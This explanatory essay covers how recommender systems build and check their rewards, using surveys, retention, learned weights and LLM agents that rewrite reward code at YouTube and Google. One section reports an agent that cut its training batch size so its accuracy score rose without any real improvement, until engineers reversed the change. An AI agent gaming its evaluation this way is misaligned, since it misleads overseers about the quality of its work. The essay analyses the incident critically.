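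Outside researchers can use surveys to check a ranking too. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

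Overall, users slightly preferred Twitter's engagement ranking to the chronological list. They wanted to see more tweets like 64.8% of those in the ranking and 62.6% of those in the list. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list.

| Share of political tweets | Chronological | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants more like it | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Reader does not want more like it | 16.2% | 22.0% |
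| Author seems at least slightly angry | 52% | 62% |
| Right-leaning tweets, for left-leaning readers | 8% | 16% |
| Left-leaning tweets, for right-leaning readers | 21% | 21% |

The engagement ranking doubled the share of opposing views that left-leaning readers saw but barely changed it for right-leaning readers. Both groups felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement-ranked tweets than after reading the chronological ones. Right-leaning readers also felt better about their own side, while the change among left-leaning readers was too small to distinguish from chance. About 77% of the participants leaned left, so the averages mostly describe left-leaning readers.

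Twitter had found in its own experiments that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. A company that judged the ranking by time spent would have missed that people wanted less of the political content the ranking selected.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same twenty or so tweets by what each reader said she wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. About a third of its political tweets still attacked those opponents, about the same share as in Twitter's ranking. When a reader wanted several tweets equally, her answers didn't determine their order, so the researchers made their own judgement that less hostility was better and ranked the less hostile tweets higher. This cut the share to 17% without making the feed any less popular.

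Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a later survey of 715 X users, which compared their personal values, rather than their wishes, with the posts in their feeds. X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. This is weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than the Twitter audit, because people may want to read things they disagree with.

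### How Netflix weights plays by what tends to follow

Netflix judges plays by later behaviour. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a recommender built on a large language model, which reads a member's viewing history as text and learns to predict what she will choose next. Left to itself, such a model might recommend whatever gets an immediate click or encourages binge-watching. Netflix therefore gives each past choice a weight, so that some count more than others in training. In simplified form, the model minimises

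loss = −Σ wₙ · log p(iₙ | xₙ)

where *xₙ* is a member's history and context, *iₙ* is the title she chose, and *wₙ* is the weight. Separate models set the weights. A choice gets a larger one if, in past data, choices like it went with members returning, exploring more of the catalogue or continuing to watch.

Suppose 60 of 100 members with the same history chose a thriller and 40 chose a documentary series. With equal weights, the model learns probabilities of 60% and 40% and ranks the thriller first. If each choice of the documentary counts twice, the totals become 60 and 80, so the model learns probabilities of 43% and 57% and ranks the documentary first.

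Netflix bases the weighting partly on satisfaction, but also uses it to balance films against games, podcasts and live events for business reasons. The link with later behaviour is only a correlation, as it was when Pinterest looked for signs of retention in users' behaviour.

In a four-week A/B test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the new recommender improved the company's core metric by 0.006%, which is statistically significant at that scale. But the test compared an entire new system with the old one, and Li and colleagues report no results for a version without the weights, so we can't tell whether the weights helped.

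### Do satisfied users come back?

If satisfied users reliably returned, a company could build much the same reward from either surveys or retention. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether they do, using three survey questions at Meta in 18 countries. They trained a model to predict whether a user would return the next day, using four weeks of the user's past activity and many other inputs, then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

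| Survey answer added | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Video was worth the time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Video matched interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Meta uses the question about interests for Reels, so its report of better retention from that model is a little surprising. The results are compatible, because one good video may have almost no effect on tomorrow's visit even if a month of better videos does have an effect. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong correlation at TikTok between the share of satisfied survey answers and the number of daily users, but gives no figure.

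Bakhshi and colleagues also ran a 14-day live test of a ranking that used predicted answers to the question about returning. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%. They say that a two-week test cannot establish longer-term value to users.

### Who answers surveys

Surveys can reproduce the problem they are meant to solve, because if one group rarely answers, a model trained on the answers will mostly learn what satisfies everyone else. Yu and colleagues found that TikTok users differ in how willing they are to answer surveys. Christakopoulou and others had already published a paper in 2020 on separating satisfaction from response rates.

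TikTok uses a standard correction called inverse propensity weighting. A model predicts each user's chance of answering a survey, and TikTok weights each answer by 1 divided by that chance. In the invented example below, 80% of the users who are likely to answer are satisfied, compared with only 40% of those who are unlikely to answer.

| Users | Surveys shown | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight of each answer | Satisfied, after weighting |
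|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen (10% answer) | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Reluctant (2% answer) | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 50 | 400 |

Without weights, 88 of 120 answers are favourable, or 73%. With them, the estimate is 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%, which is correct.

The correction worked at TikTok by the available measures. Yu and colleagues tested the model on the quarter of users least likely to answer surveys. It gave a higher risk score to a video that a user disliked than to one that a user did not 86% of the time, up from 71%, where guessing would give 50%. In live tests, the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. But the accuracy figures come from people who did answer, so they don't measure how well the model works for people who never do.

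The method also assumes that, among people the model treats as alike, answering is unrelated to satisfaction. Suppose satisfied people in the reluctant group answer more readily, so that 14 of the 20 who answered were satisfied. The group's true satisfaction rate is still 40%, but the weighted estimate for everyone becomes 75%. Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest that something like this happens at Google, where most ratings are high and people may be more likely to answer when they especially liked an item.

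Large weights also magnify noise. If one reluctant user taps an answer at random, it counts as 50 people's answers. Yu and colleagues list random answers as an unsolved problem.

### When a 3 means "good"

Even if everyone answered, people might use the scale differently. Two viewers might enjoy the same videos equally, but one gives a 4 to anything decent, while the other gives decent videos a 3 and saves 4 for exceptional ones. For a decent video, a good model would predict an 85% chance of a 4 or 5 from the first viewer and 30% from the second. Under Google's rule, the video earns a reward when the first viewer watches it and nothing when the second does. If the second viewer's sessions contain only decent videos, the system learns nothing from them about what to show her.

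Comments caused the same problem in the two-group example. Bakhshi and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the training data because they made the model less accurate. Meta would therefore discard the second viewer's 3s.

A company could compare each rating with the same person's usual rating, but that takes several answers per person, which Yu and colleagues say are hard to get. It could instead compare each rating with the average for the user's group. But if a group gives low ratings because its recommendations are bad, this adjustment would make them look normal. Spotify's group thresholds for listening time had the same weakness.

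Surveys still have an advantage over comments and clicks here. Everyone answers the same question, and a 5 presumably means better than a 1 to nearly everyone, whereas a comment can be praise or complaint. The differences between groups should therefore be smaller, though none of these companies has published how large they are.

### How long a survey-based reward lasts

A model trained on one old survey would go out of date much as hand-set weights do. In the earlier example of a video app that starts playing everything automatically, the share of plays that users value falls from 60% to 27%. A model trained before the redesign would still treat a play as good evidence of satisfaction. If the company keeps surveying users, the new answers show the change even if no one suspects it.

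A large company can collect enough answers to repeat its surveys often. Estimating that 27% to within 3 percentage points takes about 840 answers, which means sending 42,000 surveys at Google's response rate. Estimating it separately for ten groups would take ten times as many. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, and Google retrains its system continuously on data less than 24 hours old. A small service might need months to notice the same change.

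Recent survey answers may also have little influence if a model learns from far more clicks at the same time. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues that most existing methods have difficulty keeping scarce survey answers aligned with plentiful behavioural data, especially when models learn continuously.

Netflix has measured how quickly its predictions go out of date, but not how quickly its reward does. Extra training on recent data improved the accuracy of its rankings by 35% to 50% when the underlying language model was new, and by about 80% two weeks later. Members' interests and the popularity of titles had changed by then. This is a good reason to retrain often, but it doesn't show whether the kinds of plays that were associated with long-term use last year still are.

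Some parts of a survey-based reward change only when people change them, including the question, which answers count as satisfied, Google's cutoff of 0.75, and the weight of the survey term in Meta's formula. If users became choosier and gave fewer 4s, more items would fall below the cutoff and earn nothing. Producers might also learn to ask for good ratings, as they already ask for likes. Continuous surveys should make a reward last longer, but this hasn't been shown, since the longest test described here ran for little more than a month.

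### The case for trusting behaviour

Some people would rather judge a recommender by what users do than by surveys. Behaviour covers the 98% who ignore Google's surveys, and it takes users some time or effort. A Netflix member can say she wants documentaries and then choose comedies every night, and her choices may well reflect what she enjoys after work better than her answer does. In the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, and reported feeling both happier and angrier after reading its tweets.

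Ranking by stated wishes can also narrow what people see. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of X users, warned that re-ranking feeds by users' stated values could do little more than echo their tastes. The effect may depend on the subject. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated wishes removed political opponents from feeds, but they cite research on Facebook in which the same approach reduced the bias towards people of the user's own race or religion.

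The main argument against relying on behaviour is that people have inconsistent preferences and act on impulse in ways they would not choose on reflection. Suppose someone watches two-minute videos and, after each one, has an 80% chance of being drawn into another. She watches five videos on average, which takes ten minutes. A new ranking picks more gripping videos and raises the chance to 90%, so she now watches ten videos on average. If she valued each old video at 3 and values each new one at 1, her time on the app doubles while the total value to her falls from 15 to 10.

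Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have studied this problem theoretically. According to Milli and colleagues, the three researchers suggest ways for a platform to find out whether it is catering too much to quick, intuitive reactions and failing to provide value that users would recognise on reflection.

Return visits are a better check than viewing time if people decide whether to return when they are not in the middle of watching. The viewer in the example might think about her wasted evenings and open the app less often, and retention would then show harm that viewing time did not. But if she opens the app out of habit whenever she has a spare minute, retention will rise along with her viewing time. Meta's question about returning does not solve this, because someone who regrets her scrolling but knows her habits would truthfully answer "very likely".

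## Letting software retune the reward

A company can learn from surveys and return visits that its reward is failing, but changing the formula by hand is slow. Some companies now have software learn the formula's weights from experiments. At YouTube, Google also uses agents (programs built on a language model that can run tools) to search the logs, write new reward code and test it on viewers.

### Weights as a decision

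Jeunen and colleagues treat a list of weights *a* as an action and the north star metric *R* as its payoff. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing *a*, and the software looks for the policy with the highest average payoff. To avoid a separate A/B test for every candidate, it gives randomly varied weights to a sample of users and estimates from their behaviour how a different policy would have done:

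average of R under π = average under π₀ of [π(a) / π₀(a)] · R

Here *π₀* is the random policy that collected the data. Spotify reweighted its listening records in the same way, but its bandit chose from a fixed set of items. A weight can take any value, so almost no user will have received exactly the weights under consideration. Jeunen and colleagues therefore also count users who had similar weights, and give more influence to those whose weights were closer. Including a wider range of weights makes the estimate steadier but makes the candidates harder to tell apart.

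The set of weights with the highest estimated gain often ranks first by chance, so the software instead maximises the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error. For example, one set might have an estimated gain of 3% with a standard error of 2.5 points, and another a gain of 1% with a standard error of 0.3 points. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors leaves −1.9% and +0.4%, so the software picks the second set. This makes it less likely to choose weights that only looked good by chance, but it doesn't help if the payoff measures the wrong thing.

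Retention was too noisy to learn from. The researchers randomised the weights on nine signals for 4.5 million users over three weeks, and the estimated effect on retained users was still so uncertain that it could have been an increase of up to 300%. Although the method was meant to pursue the north star directly, they replaced retention with a proxy called a "learnt reward", which is fitted to past A/B tests so that it detects improvements in the north star with less noise.

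They tested the learned weights for two weeks on two short-video platforms, against weights hand-tuned over several rounds. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change. Retention here means using the app the next day.

| Measure | Platform A, one set of weights (6.4 million users) | Platform B, one set per feed (10 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
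| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The proxy rose on both platforms, but retention clearly rose only on platform B. That is still a good result against a baseline that people had tuned repeatedly. A company could also repeat the procedure whenever it thought its weights were out of date.

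The weights never varied by user, and the results are averages. On platform A, the interval for retention is 0.12 points wide. For a group with a tenth of the users, it would be about 0.38 points wide, so the test could easily miss a loss of 0.1% in that group.

### Weights chosen for each visit

Pinterest's system, which Zhou and colleagues built for the homefeed, does vary the weights between users. It controls only two of them, the weight on saves and the weight on related pins, and leaves the rest at their hand-set values. On 1.25% of requests for the feed, it picks one of 49 pairs of weights at random. A model trained on 14 days of these records then estimates, for each pair, how likely this user is to save at least one pin and how likely she is to see at least one related pin. The system uses the pair that maximises

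α · (chance of a related pin) + (1 − α) · (chance of a save)

Managers set *α*, and can change it without retraining anything.

The personal weights raised saves by 0.12%, related pins by 0.21% and successful sessions by 0.11% compared with the hand-tuned weights. Pinterest also tried fixed weights that matched the averages of the personal weights. These did not reproduce the gains, so the improvement came from varying the weights between requests.

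Zhou and colleagues also gave each of three user groups its own *α*, and are among the few to publish results by group. Core users had saved something on at least 4 of the past 28 days, and casual users had been active on at least 4. The table shows the change in successful sessions.

| Setting | Core | Casual | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +0.02% | −0.03% | −0.11% | −0.01% |
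| Balanced | −0.01% | +0.09% | −0.09% | +0.02% |
| Favours related pins | +0.04% | +0.32% | −0.03% | +0.17% |

The least active users did slightly worse under all three settings. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but the best total came almost entirely from casual users.

The estimates from old records were also misleading for the least active group. They predicted that saves would rise by 3.12% under the balanced setting and 0.70% under the one that favours related pins. In the live test, saves fell by 1.42% and 2.44%. Zhou and colleagues call the estimates strongly consistent with the live results because the correlation for this group is 0.93. But a correlation across three settings mainly shows that the estimates ranked the settings correctly, which they can do even if they predict a rise where there is a fall.

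Personal weights do not help if the target is wrong. Suppose software chooses each user's weights to collect as many likes and comments as possible. In the two-group example, item 1 draws 0.25 likes and comments per impression and item 2 draws 0.22, so the software shows item 1 to group B, whose comments are mostly complaints. If the target were return visits, and annoyed users came back less, the software could learn to show group B item 2. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their system optimises immediate engagement and does not capture retention.

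Other systems that learn personal weights have the same limit. *UMRE* (2025) reports an A/B test on a short-video platform with over 400 million users, in which a learned, personalised combination of predictions beat a formula on every interaction measured. These included comments, so more comments counted as success whatever their content. *GRADE* (2025) treats each click or purchase as showing which weights would have been best for that user, although people also click on things they dislike. *DCEO* (2026), a paper on shopping search, objects that such methods still aim at behaviour that earns money, or at hand-built rewards for satisfaction and retention.

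It can also be hard to know in advance which users need a different setting. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) describes an experiment on about 20 million users that changed how much newer titles counted in a recommender's training. The change helped highly engaged users and newer users more, and applying it only to some users raised engagement more than applying it to everyone or to no one. In a second experiment, which gave the recommender more information about newly launched titles, less engaged, longer-standing users gained more instead. A company that divided its users once and kept the same groups for every change would have got one of these wrong. Even with so many users, the raw effects across 100 types of user were very noisy, and the researchers had to smooth them.

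Learned weights need upkeep too. Pinterest's system chooses weights from information about the user and the visit, not from the ranking model's predictions. If a retrained model raised all its predictions of saves by 20%, the system would keep choosing the same weights until it had learned from new records. That could take a couple of weeks, which is still much shorter than the delay with weights that nobody revisits for a year. Zhou and colleagues say that large shifts of this kind require retraining, and that Pinterest can return to fixed weights in the meantime.

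### Agents that write YouTube's reward

All these methods adjust numbers in a formula that people wrote. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that also rewrite the formula. YouTube's reward is code that turns viewers' recorded behaviour into the number its ranking model learns to predict. The agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro language model and can also change the ranking model's structure and training.

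An offline agent proposes changes to the reward. It first queries the logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also have longer watch times. It then edits the reward code and trains a ranking model on the new reward.

The agent can't judge a new reward by how accurately the model predicts it, because some rewards are easier to predict than others. A model that forecasts only clicks will make smaller errors than one that forecasts both clicks and satisfaction. The agent therefore uses a proxy that stays the same for every reward, such as how closely the model's predictions match which videos people go on to watch for longer than a set time.

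An online agent decides once a day which proposals to try on real viewers. It trains the most promising models, gives each a share of live traffic, records the north star metrics and shuts down the experiments that fall behind. Both agents read a shared journal of every past attempt and its results. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results of the live experiments.

The agents' new reward multiplies the old one by a factor based on whether the viewer is actively engaging with the site. YouTube has published only an outline of the code, in which the factor starts at 1 and falls towards a minimum as an unnamed quantity rises. The factor might, for example, reduce the credit for a video that keeps playing after the viewer has left the room. Spotify's listening times had the same problem when people fell asleep.

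The agents also retuned four numbers in the existing reward, this time using only live tests. In two weeks they found values that improved both of YouTube's main measures, which engineers had failed to do in several months of trying. In the table, the surface is the page where people watch videos, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Change to the reward | YouTube-level metric | Surface metric |
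|---|---|---|
| New term for active engagement | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Four numbers retuned | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

Gains of this size are respectable for a mature system. The agents' improvements, including changes to the model and its training, beat 64% of the launches engineers had made by hand in the previous six months on the YouTube-level metric, and 73% on the surface metric. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, not counting the computing to train and test the ranking models. The agents ran on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten, or somewhat more, for the engineers.

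Running so many experiments also makes lucky results more likely. The surface gains are at least five standard errors from zero, so luck is an implausible explanation for them. The YouTube-level gains are about three standard errors from zero, and testing a few hundred useless changes could well produce one gain that large by chance. Wang and colleagues don't mention repeating the successful tests.

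The successful retuning shows that software can take over much of the work of revising a reward, at a cost that is small for a company of YouTube's size. It doesn't prove that the old reward had gone out of date, since the four numbers may never have been at their best values.

The reported results are all averages over users, so they don't show whether the reward became fairer between groups. Wang and colleagues note that older tuning tools cannot hypothesize that some group of users is under-served and write code to fix it. An agent that can query the logs presumably could, but none of the reported discoveries involves an under-served group. In the two-group example, an agent told to raise the average would find the shared weight that harms group B, and would find it sooner than a person would.

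### What people still decide

*AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos, uses agents to set the weights in its scoring formula. One agent proposes new weights and explains each change, a second rejects the weaker proposals, and a third sets up A/B tests and records the results. In the main ranking step, the new weights raised two unnamed engagement measures by 0.62% and 0.19%. The second agent evidently improves the results. In an earlier step that cuts down the pool of candidates, the same two measures rose by 0.75% and 0.90% with it, and by 0.29% and 0.26% without it.

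Wu and colleagues say that any change to the underlying models invalidates the previous settings, so they want software to find new ones each time. Someone still has to review each A/B test before it starts, although they claim that their system no longer needs human effort. People also supply the north star metrics, their order of priority and the range of values the agents may try. Managers periodically revise those metrics to suit the company's strategy.

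*RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou in which people keep a similar role. Experts choose the objective, the measure of success and a list of directions to explore, such as the model's structure or its training objective. A bandit algorithm picks the next direction, balancing those that have worked before against those whose value is still uncertain, and a language model writes the code. In a seven-day test on video adverts, the system raised revenue by 0.534%. Ling and colleagues report no measure of what viewers thought of the adverts, so the test shows only that the system can raise revenue, which it was built to do.

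Agents also seem unlikely to question an objective unless asked. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models 12 hours at a time to improve six existing recommenders. The average improvement was 16.1%. Of the 4,425 experiments the agents ran, 91.7% were engineering adjustments, mostly tuning settings or averaging several models together. Only 1.0%, or about 44 experiments, changed what the recommender was trained to achieve. A language model classified the experiments, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

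This is consistent with the YouTube result, because YouTube's engineers assigned an agent specifically to the reward and told it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation. Without that instruction, their agents tended to propose nearly identical settings, such as 0.1 and then 0.11. Tian and colleagues' agents likewise scored 14% higher on average when given ideas from published research and competition winners than when they worked alone.

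The agents did worst on a recommender that handles both search and recommendations. Five of the seven combinations of language model and software made it worse, because the agents had trouble improving one task without harming the other. A company that asked agents to serve two groups of users with one formula would be giving them a similar problem. Tian and colleagues could see the harm because they had a separate score for each task, but most companies have no such score for each group of users.

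### An agent that made the test easier

A fast search for a high score will also find ways to raise the score without improving anything. Google's agents for the retrieval step did this. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents completed 41 experiments in about two days and improved the model's ranking accuracy by 19.9% in offline tests. In a live test, the winning model raised "user satisfaction" by 3.77%, though the paper doesn't explain how Google measured it.

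The largest single gain came from changing how much each watched video counted in the model's training. The agents weighted each video by how long the user watched it, and later settled on the square root of the watch time. An hour of watching then counts ten times as much as 36 seconds, instead of a hundred times. Although people did not choose this rule, it still treats watch time as evidence of satisfaction.

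In a separate session, an agent raised the score without making the model better at finding videos people wanted. During training, the model has to pick out the video a user watched from the others in the same batch of data. The agent cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000. The score rose because a blind guess was now right one time in 1,000 instead of about one in 8,000. Engineers noticed and reversed the change.

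They could catch it because they knew exactly what the score was supposed to measure and why a smaller batch would inflate it. A flaw in a proxy for satisfaction is harder to see. If some viewers regret their long watches, a reward that predicts long watches will still score well in YouTube's offline check. The live test will not reveal the flaw either if the north star metric also counts viewing time.

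The agents were also short-sighted. When Pan and colleagues allowed only brief training runs, the agents favoured extremely aggressive learning rates, which make a model improve quickly at first. Early results from live tests could mislead an agent in a similar way. An agent that judged Facebook's removal of its quality terms after a month would have kept the change, because the harm appeared only later.

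### When a learned reward favours the same products for everyone

A learned reward can also fail without anyone tampering with the test. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recommend products from Amazon's beauty and sports sections. The reward came from a second model that scores how well each product suits each user, based on what other people bought.

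The score for user *u* and product *i* has two parts:

score(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

The first, *m*, is the product's average score over all users. The second, *ε*, is how far this user's score is above or below that average. Li and colleagues trained the language model on the whole score and on each part separately. The table shows how many different products each version ranked first for at least one user, and how often its top ten included the user's actual next product. They tried two ways of representing products to the model, and the table covers one of them.

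| Reward used in training | Beauty: different first choices | Beauty: hits | Sports: different first choices | Sports: hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Whole score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Product average only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| User's deviation only | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |

Training on the whole score narrowed the recommendations in both sections. In the beauty section, the hit rate barely changed, so a company that checked only average accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. But among users whose next product was in the middle three-fifths by popularity, the hit rate fell by 9% to 56%, depending on the section and how products were represented.

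When the scoring model ranked the beauty products directly, it put 3,407 different ones first, so it did not cause the lack of variety. Li and colleagues show that the shared part of the score contributes to the narrowing. This is likely because the shared part is easier to learn. A short list of products that score well with everyone earns a fairly high reward, while learning how each user differs takes much more effort for a smaller gain.

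Suppose a bestselling cream has an average score of 6 and a little-known oil has an average of 2. One user's score is 1 below average for the cream and 2.5 above average for the oil, so her scores are 5 and 4.5. Training on these scores favours the cream. Subtracting the averages gives rewards of −1 for the cream and 2.5 for the oil, so training then favours the oil.

Subtracting the averages can lower the hit rate, because the cream did score slightly higher for her. The rate fell from 8.4% to 8.1% in the beauty section but rose slightly in the sports section. A further correction, which also adjusts for how widely each product's scores vary, increased variety even more, to 1,915 different first choices in beauty and 1,652 in sports. It also raised the hit rate for users with middling tastes to between 1.3 and 2.8 times what it was under the whole score.

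These experiments used old purchase records rather than live users, and the reward was a single learned score, not a weighted sum of signals. They still give unusually direct evidence that optimising a reward can hurt some users while the average barely changes, even when the reward contains good information about each person.

The correction can go out of date as well. Li and colleagues calculate each product's average only once, before training. If the oil later became a bestseller, the software would still subtract its old average of 2 and recommend it too widely. The researchers leave it to future work to develop corrections that adapt as users and products change.
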